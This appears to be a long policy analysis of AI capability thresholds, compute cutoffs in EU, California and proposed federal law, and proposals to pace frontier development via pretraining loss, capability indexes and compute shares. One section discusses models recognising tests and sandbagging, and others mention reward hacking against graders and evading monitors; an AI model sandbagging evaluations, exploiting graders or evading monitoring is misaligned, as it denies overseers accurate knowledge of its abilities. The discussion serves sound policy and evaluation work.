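In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

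METR soon came to depend more on information from Anthropic. Its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR also had ten working days of access to run a few tests of its own. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought full automation of AI research was unlikely but said it was uncertain about this.

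New tests go out of date quickly. A model's "time horizon" is METR's term for the length of task the model can complete, measured in human working time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. At that rate, if the hardest tasks in a suite take a person one week, the hardest tasks in an equivalent suite a year later would need to take about two months. METR would have to pay several people to spend two months on each task, or estimate how long it would take.

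METR published an updated chart on 20 November. The report's title describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks estimated to take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

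Replacing a company's whole research staff is one of the two ways a model can reach Anthropic's research threshold, and these results are evidence that models cannot yet do it. But while a computer can mark a coding task the same way every time, the score for a new evaluation depends on what METR's employees find useful. If two companies had their own staff mark such an evaluation, they could reach different verdicts on equally capable models.

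Time horizons are imprecise even for ordinary tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If time horizons double every four months, that is nearly five months of progress. So if a company defined a capability level as a particular time horizon, the date its models reached that level could be anywhere in a period of almost ten months.

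### "Cannot rule out"

This uncertainty explains why Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 acted when they could no longer rule out that a model had reached a level. Under this trigger, a company with imprecise tests acts earlier, but a company that hardly looks for danger may find no reason to act at all.

The trigger also makes it unclear when a model has crossed into a level. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, but its 18 August post cited only "preliminary evidence", and confirmation came on 1 September. A rival that had promised to match OpenAI's precautions once OpenAI reached that level could reasonably have chosen any of the three dates.

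Anthropic's research threshold has the same problem, even though it includes a number. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to less than a twofold acceleration. Zinner reports that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. If progress is ninefold in a normal year, an acceleration of 1.97 makes it about 76-fold (9^1.97), compared with 81-fold at the threshold of two. Nobody can measure capability precisely enough to tell these apart. The definition also requires a judgement about how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

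The company may also notice too late that it has reached a capability level. Anthropic's October prospectus warned that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later Anthropic added that this had already happened. Its policy therefore allows it to act on what it expects, which is safer than waiting but harder for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. That is a good reason to keep it secret, but those same developers would need it to know whether Anthropic had reached the capability level.

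### Models that recognise tests

A low score on a capability test is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. Some models can tell that they are being tested, and might then behave better than usual or deliberately do badly (known as sandbagging). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI is still developing tests for sandbagging.

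An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test detects the ability 90% of the time if the model tries. A harmless model always gets a low score. After a low score, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%.

Suppose a dangerous model recognises the test and hides its ability half the time. It gets a low score 55% of the time, and a model with a low score has about a 19% chance of being dangerous. A company that wants that chance to be below 5% could rule out the ability in the first case but not in this one, even though the score is the same.

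Google's new level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) addresses this problem directly. But the models with the most of this ability are also the most likely to recognise the tests used to measure it.

### Words and numbers under pressure

People can easily see when a numerical threshold changes. The 10^26 cutoff in Biden's executive order lost its legal force the day President Trump revoked the order, and nobody had to work out whether the cutoff's meaning had shifted since 2023.

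Anthropic's threshold for autonomous AI went through six versions between September 2023 and July 2026. At first, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt would have triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this to a checkpoint that prompted more testing, and added a threshold for AI research. It split the new threshold in two in March 2025, replaced it in the February 2026 rewrite, and reworded it in April and July. Anthropic logged and explained the changes, and some made the definition clearer. Still, a rival that wanted to match Anthropic's threshold would have had no fixed version to match, and a Schelling fence usually gives way through small changes made for good reasons.

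A company can also weaken a threshold without changing its text. Anthropic's research threshold depends on whether it is "plausible" that an acceleration is "substantially attributable" to automation. Anthropic could read those words strictly one year and loosely the next, and outsiders would find it hard to show that it had broken its policy. A cutoff of 10^26 operations leaves much less room for argument once everyone knows what counts towards the total.

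Legislators can still weaken the duties attached to a compute threshold without changing the number. California's SB 53 kept the 10^26 cutoff from SB 1047 but dropped that bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

A capability level tied to a widely feared harm is harder to weaken than a compute threshold. A legislature could raise a cutoff from 10^26 to 10^27 and call it a technical update, but a company would cause a scandal if it announced that it would now let its models help novices make biological weapons. All three companies have kept a level for biological weapons through every revision, while OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and Anthropic downgraded self-copying. Even when Anthropic withdrew its general promise in February 2026, it committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons.

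The biological levels may also have survived because filtering dangerous questions costs much less than pausing development. Public alarm about a harm protects only part of a capability level. It makes biological weapons hard to remove from the list, but few people would notice a change in how much help counts as significant or which thieves the company must be able to stop.

Numerical thresholds therefore seem harder to reinterpret quietly, while levels tied to a recognised harm are harder to abandon openly. Quiet reinterpretation is probably the bigger danger in company policies, because the company that would benefit from a looser reading also decides what the words mean. An outside body could remove much of that freedom by fixing the test in advance, but replacing an outdated test would reopen the question of where the line should be.

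## Moving a compute cutoff and adding other tests

Revising a compute cutoff also reopens the question of where it should be. If legislators leave it unchanged, better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute than the cutoff. But if legislators change it often, companies can no longer assume that their rivals are planning around the same number.

In the game between two laboratories, a cutoff can still prevent a race if the chance of its moving is small enough. A holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will too. Suppose A is 90% sure that B wants to hold back, but sees a 30% chance that a regulator will move the cutoff while both are planning their training runs, so that B follows a different cutoff. A's estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and it races. If the chance of a change were 20%, the estimate would be 0.72 and A would still hold back.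 A change that both laboratories knew about in advance would do much less damage, because both could plan for it.

### A cutoff that falls on schedule

A legislature could publish every future value of the cutoff at the start. Suppose it sets the cutoff at 10^26 operations in January 2027 and divides it by three every year. After t years the cutoff is

10^26 / 3^t.

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model exactly at the cutoff t years after 2027 is as capable as one that would have taken 10^26 × (g/3)^t operations in 2027. Published estimates of g range from about 1.8 to 6.

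| January | Cutoff | Equivalent in 2027 operations if g = 6 | Equivalent in 2027 operations if g = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2028 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2029 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 2030 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

If progress is fast, the scheduled cutoff will be eight times too high by 2030, while a fixed one would be 216 times too high. If progress is slow, the scheduled cutoff will be about five times too low and the fixed one about six times too high, so the scheduled cutoff is only slightly closer to the right level. This assumes that 10^26 was the right starting point, which nobody has shown.

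The schedule for lowering the cutoff could itself be a focal point, because two companies planning runs for 2029 could each work out the same number from the date. A written agreement can use a number that nobody would guess, such as 1.1 × 10^25 or the 3.67% limit on Iran's uranium enrichment. The legislature could also keep the numbers round by dividing the cutoff by ten every two years, which is equivalent to dividing it by about 3.2 each year.

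Formulas that depend on new measurements would work less well. If the cutoff were tied to the latest estimate of algorithmic efficiency, people would argue about the estimate every year. A cutoff set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would suit the AI Act, which defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. But developers often keep secret how much compute they use, and a company could exempt its smaller rivals from regulation by training one much larger model.

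California's vetoed SB 1047 used a simpler kind of indexing, which would have adjusted the bill's dollar thresholds every year for consumer prices, rounded to the nearest $100, according to the text in AGORA. After a year of 3.2% inflation, $100 million would have become $103.2 million. That figure is hard to remember, but anyone could have checked it.

A scheduled cutoff should rise as training runs grow if it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, and fall as methods improve if it is meant to pick out dangerous ones. Lowering the cutoff gets politically harder over time. If computation keeps getting cheaper at the rate assumed earlier, a run of 3.7 × 10^24 operations will cost about $500,000 in 2030, which many small companies and universities could afford. They would press the legislature to suspend the next reduction, and if companies expected them to succeed, no one would plan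 around the published numbers any more.

A schedule still has the advantage that each reduction happens unless opponents win a vote to stop it. Under a fixed cutoff, supporters have to win a vote for any change. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent, since it set dated cuts in the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and governments later brought the dates forward several times without the agreement collapsing.

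### Who can change the number

Existing laws leave changes to a compute cutoff to officials or legislators. In the EU, Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 cutoff when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but has no rule for cases where better algorithms favour a lower cutoff and more efficient hardware favours a higher one.

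Designating individual models below the cutoff is less disruptive than moving it, because the Commission can correct one mistake without changing the threshold for everyone else. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models that pose systemic risk, so rivals can see which ones it has added. But designation is slow because the Commission has to build a case for each model, and a developer can release several in a year.

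California considered a similar delegation and rejected it. According to *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, but amendments made to meet opponents' concerns removed this power. The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Only the legislature can now change the cutoff, which makes it more predictable for companies but slower to update. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so if the legislature acted in 2027 on advice it received that January, the new number would apply from 2028. If algorithmic progress were sixfold per year, a cutoff that was right when the advice arrived would by then be six times too high.

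The advice comes from the California Department of Technology, which took public comments until 1 June 2026 and must report by 1 January 2027. It is meant to keep the definition of a "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That wording could mean the models with the most compute or the most ability. The difference used to be small, but it became important when Anthropic disclosed in December that some of its frontier-advancing models took fewer than 10^26 operations. The department would have reason to keep or raise the compute cutoff if it measures the frontier by compute, but to lower it if it measures by ability.

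The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of the state law. This makes it easier to agree on one number. If Congress set the cutoff at 10^25 and left the state laws in force, California would have a legal reason to follow. New York and Illinois would have a practical reason to do the same, because they copied California's definition.

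Federal legislators have proposed a much narrower power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could raise the thresholds but never lower them. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the compute cutoff as 10^26. The Under Secretary would review it at least every two years, publish the reasons for each decision and give 180 days' notice of any increase.

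The notice period is well designed because it gives companies about half a year to adjust their expectations together. Allowing the Under Secretary to raise the threshold but not lower it is harder to defend. The bill tells the Under Secretary to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency, but those advances usually justify a lower threshold. The Under Secretary could therefore exempt harmless models but could not add dangerous ones. Companies below the threshold would benefit from knowing that no official could lower it to cover them, but that assurance would not improve public safety.

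### What California's November report would change

California's other 2026 review, led by the state's Government Operations Agency, may make the cutoff matter less. Under its recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for every AI company and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. None of the three recommendations in the governor's summary changes the 10^26 figure. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

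A company could not escape such standards by keeping its training run below 10^26 operations. But the state would have to decide what makes a business an AI company, and small developers would lose the cutoff's protection. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

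### Compute first, then a capability test

Legislators can also leave the cutoff where it is and add a second test to correct for models it misclassifies. For example, they can use compute to select models for closer review, then use a capability test to determine which of those models are subject to the full duties. The EU does this when it lets a provider argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. An early version of SB 1047 went further. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it determined that its model could not cause massive harm and sent its reasoning to a new state agency.

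Adding a second test reduces over-inclusion and makes a low cutoff more practical, because crossing the cutoff may lead only to some testing. A cutoff set at a tenth of the compute level that worries the regulator takes about 15 months to become too high if efficiency improves sixfold a year, and about 25 months if it improves threefold. The regulator could therefore revise a low cutoff less often.

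The design is less simple than it seems. A developer can't know before training whether its model will pass the capability test, and its rivals may never learn how close the result was. If the developer judges its own model, as it would have under SB 1047, it has an obvious incentive to find the model harmless. A capability test therefore does poorly on all of California's criteria for a good definition (simplicity, early determination and outside verification).

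### Compute plus the size of the company

A revenue test protects small developers from duties they can't afford. But it doesn't measure danger, and it makes it harder to tell which companies the law covers, because a rival can estimate a model's compute but may not know a private company's revenue. A company can also cross the threshold because its revenue grew, without changing its models.

The details of a size test determine which companies it covers. The FRONTIER Act's main tier covers companies that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Its top tier raises the revenue figure to $5 billion and the spending figure to $10 billion. Because a company must meet both conditions, a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing is outside both tiers, even if it is trying to build something more dangerous than any product on the market.

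Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed giving the company's size a larger role. Under its entity-based approach, a characteristic of the developer, such as its total yearly spending on AI research and development or on compute, would trigger the rules, which would focus on how the developer runs its operations. The approach would keep some rules about particular models and uses but give them less emphasis.

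A trigger based on spending on AI research would cover a company like Anthropic even if all its finished models were below 10^26 operations. It would also remove the incentive to shrink a training run to stay below a compute threshold. But regulators would have to define AI research spending, which is difficult for a conglomerate whose engineers work on many things, and they might miss a small group that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

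Laboratories also can't use a company-size test to decide when to hold back. With a compute cutoff, two rivals could agree to pause before any training run that would cross it. A spending threshold determines which companies have duties, and once a company has crossed it, its rivals have nothing further to watch for. Entity-based regulation may therefore suit audits and disclosure better than coordinated restraint.

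Three invented companies show how differently the designs work. The start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, earns $20 million a year from AI and spends $60 million a year on research. The laboratory has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and has no significant products, with $10 million in revenue, but it spends $1.5 billion a year on research. The large company used 5 × 10^25 operations to train its largest model, earns $3 billion a year from AI and spends $2 billion a year on research. The fourth rule in the table comes from Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, and the last applies the Carnegie idea with an invented figure.

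| Who has the main duties? | Start-up | Laboratory | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California: 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, main tier: 10^26, with both size conditions | No | No | No |
| Anthropic: 10^25, and either AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion a year | No | Yes | Yes |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | No | Yes | Yes |

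California would still require the laboratory to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents. The last two rows match because a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for about 100 training runs of 10^25 operations at 2024 prices. In Anthropic's version, the size conditions mostly determine which companies the law covers, and the compute cutoff mainly determines which of their models it covers.

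Each added test gives companies something else to dispute. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot measure submitted to the California Attorney General, lists valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, number of AI staff and training compute above 10^26, a figure that a commission could adjust. It also sets a separate capability requirement. A definition like this might cover the right companies, but no developer could tell from memory whether a rival was covered.

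### The fight over 10^25

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called a cutoff of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the law might miss some powerful models. By June 2026 it was proposing a lower cutoff, in a federal framework for large developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Anthropic, 2026). These developers would test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the coverage criteria at least once a year. Anthropic suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

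The argument became public in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had given to some congressional offices. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

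Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. He argued that compliance costs would be harder for smaller developers to absorb than for the big laboratories, which would help the companies already in the lead.

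Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If testing and reports cost $2 million a year, they add 20% to the budget of a company whose only large expense is a $10 million training run, but 0.2% to a budget of $1 billion. A cutoff at 10^25 FLOP with no other tests would therefore favour large companies, including Anthropic.

Anthropic's June framework avoids most of this problem by covering a company only if it trains a model above the cutoff and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the October draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If a bill kept both the revenue and spending conditions,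 the start-up in the table would owe nothing, and the new costs would fall mainly on large companies with models between 10^25 and 10^26.

Sacks's point about what happens "eventually" still has some merit. Training runs above 10^25 operations will soon be so cheap that the cutoff will exclude hardly anyone. Small companies would then depend entirely on the size conditions, which a later Congress could tighten or drop. A start-up that raises several billion dollars could also pass the spending test long before it makes a profit. Fine-tuning is another possible problem, because the framework doesn't say whether a company that fine-tunes a model above the cutoff has "developed" one. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is below the existing American threshold but above the proposed one. The EU has a rule for fine-tuning, and an American law with a 10^25 cutoff would need one too.

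Sacks's claim that 10^25 is a hundred times below the frontier looks weaker than when he made it. Anthropic's disclosure four days later implies a gap of less than tenfold for most of its 2026 models, though the gap for its most powerful ones may be much closer to a hundredfold.

Sacks and Anthropic also address different questions. Sacks asks whether a model trained with 10^25 operations is among the most advanced, while Anthropic says it based its thresholds on its current understanding of the training that potentially dangerous models need. A model well behind the leaders could still help somebody make a biological weapon. But Anthropic doesn't explain in its framework how it arrived at 10^25, so a legislator who wants to know whether the danger starts there has little evidence beyond the company's word.

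Safety advocates criticized the October draft from the opposite side, mostly over other matters. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves, that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model, and that the bill would override the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Cimino conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it.

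Putting a lower number into law opened several other arguments, because changing the number takes a bill, and every interested group can use a bill to renegotiate who pays and who enforces. Keeping 10^26 avoids those arguments, which helps explain why the FRONTIER Act kept it. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's November revision of that bill would make federal law a floor that states could exceed. California could then choose a lower cutoff than Congress, though its own law directs the Department of Technology to prefer the federal definition where it can.

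## Proposed limits on loss, capability scores and research compute

Any compute cutoff a legislature sets becomes outdated as training methods improve, so by late 2026 several researchers and executives were looking for other limits that rival laboratories could share. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies explained that rivals might need a shared limit because each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

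The main candidates for limits are a model's pretraining loss, its combined score on many benchmarks, the share of a company's computing power that goes to research, and the time the company waits before using a new model to build the next one.

### Pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each position in a test document, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

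OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training, and published the results. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76.

Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.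 Further limits would follow.

Laboratories may not have long to agree on a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent rate.

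### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and raising three objections to a limit on loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises the objections.

Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's models show a bigger difference.

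| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Loss would also have been a poor guide to OpenAI's progress for several years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although reasoning and other post-training greatly improved OpenAI's models.

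Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its loss figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. The third is that companies facing limits on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes him as saying this could be "a more dangerous path". A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit its grader instead of doing the task.

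Kaplan would instead track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, and says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others. The three measures track the danger more directly than loss does. But they are harder to turn into a common limit than a single measure, because two companies could agree on all three and still disagree about what to do when only one measure looked alarming. In Schelling's tax puzzle, relevant extra details similarly made the obvious division harder to find.

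### Could laboratories share a limit on loss?

Laboratories don't have a common scale for loss yet. Each measures it on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, according to oaoage. They also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 100 on the same document. If one company divides the document into 130 tokens and the other into 150, the models' losses per token are 0.77 and 0.67. Only the second would break a rule against going below 0.70.

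This problem looks fixable. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the effect of token length. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The third party would have to keep the set secret, because a developer that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss.

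Under a limit, however, a developer would want its loss to look high. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training. To detect those, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to check for hidden capabilities.

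Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, the progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Researchers could keep finding better training methods during that time, and a company that then broke the limit could catch up very quickly. Losing the limit therefore becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. They still think even a simple version would do more good than harm, but they would prefer one that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

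Of the four criteria for a focal point, loss best meets willingness to match. Within two weeks of each other, two rivals published figures that laboratories rarely share. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Kaplan wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures. But outsiders cannot see whether laboratories comply, and The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays do not name an outside verifier.

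A limit on loss does not stand out much either. The best candidate is a perplexity of exactly 2, which falls inside Pachocki's window if he uses natural logarithms, but it would have no special meaning on another company's code. There is also no obvious next limit after 0.70, so the laboratories would have to negotiate the later limits that Pachocki wants. They would also have to agree on when they had reached the milestone for lifting each limit. If OpenAI thought its new monitors were good enough and Anthropic disagreed, only one of them might stop, and both could claim to be keeping the agreement.

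### Capability indexes

A capability index includes what a model learns from reinforcement learning, because it uses the finished model's test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks with the method that Ho and colleagues used to compare models that had never taken the same test. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once.

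For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, the formula predicts that a model with a capability of 150 will score 50%, a model at 160 will score 73%, and a model at 170 will score 88%.

The prediction depends only on the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. Adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would leave every prediction the same, so 200 is a round number only because of the scale Epoch chose. Because the method estimates all the scores together, new test results can change the score of a model that nobody has altered. A treaty or law that used the index would have to specify which version applies.

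ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposed a very specific limit on this scale. By the time models reach 205 points, companies would have to spend a quarter of their compute on safety, and a larger share after that. ptd, a pseudonymous writer, took the 25% from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs.

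The 205 comes from comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from the worst nuclear accident at $700 billion and from the worst AI attack so far at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of that attack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points. Damage would have to double about 7.3 times to rise from $4.5 billion, the middle of the range, to $700 billion. At five points per doubling, that adds 36 points to 169, which gives 205.

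ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. If danger doubled every eight points instead, the same calculation would give about 227. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210, so a limit at 227 would come too late. ptd knows that even 205 is very late, and mainly wants to set a precedent with a commitment that companies might accept.

A promise to spend a quarter of compute on safety at 205 points is easy to check because the number is specific. But companies wouldn't choose 205 independently, so, like Iran's 3.67% limit on enrichment, it would work only if the parties wrote it down and somebody checked compliance. Without a written agreement, companies would be more likely to converge on 200.

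They would also have trouble telling when a model had reached the limit. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. Between that model's release in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra's in September 2026, the best scores rose by about 1.6 points a month. The uncertainty for a single model therefore equals more than four months of progress. At that pace, models would reach 205 in the second half of 2028.

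Outsiders can test a released model, which makes a capability index easier to observe than loss, but they can't test a model used only internally unless the company gives them access. A limit would also give developers a reason to score badly, although their customers want high scores. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests including private benchmarks to make the index harder to manipulate. Even without manipulation, the score is an average, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens and ordinary at everything else could stay below the limit.

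Lifland and colleagues would use the index to monitor capability rather than to set a fixed limit. The government would limit how companies use their compute, watch whether capability still rose too fast, and adjust the limits. An error of a few points in the index would then make the adjustment slightly wrong, but would not force any company to stop.

### Shares of compute

A company could also limit how much of its compute goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project. Companies would first regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then move compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research.

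To prepare a disclosure, a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long. It would classify each job by whether it helped improve capabilities, convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of the projects it had classified as not improving capabilities. Larsen and Dean suggest sampling about 30, chosen in proportion to the compute they used.

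In their example, a company starts with about 66% of its compute going to capabilities, including a small amount that serves customers whose conversations the company trains on. Another 19% only serves customers. After the change, the first share falls to 20% and the second rises to 51%.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid improvement in AI driven by AI research, by a year. A delay of that size is plausible, because going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. Kumar and Manning say the world's AI compute grows about fourfold a year, and if a company's supply grew that fast, 15% of next year's total would be almost as much as 66% of this year's. A fixed share therefore delays research without stopping its growth. Larsen and Dean say that a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI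 takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

In the fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic disclosure method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They worry most that companies will use outside compute that never enters the log, or label capabilities research as something else. Staff could do either without intending to deceive anyone. They think more auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, could really be using 21%, which is 40% above the cap.

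The hardest part to police is whether work is labelled as safety or capabilities research. Work on making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also improves the product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will be perfect and prefer to count too much as capabilities rather than too little. The simplest robust rule would count all of a company's work, but they want a narrower one so that companies can keep doing safety research and giving outsiders access to their models.

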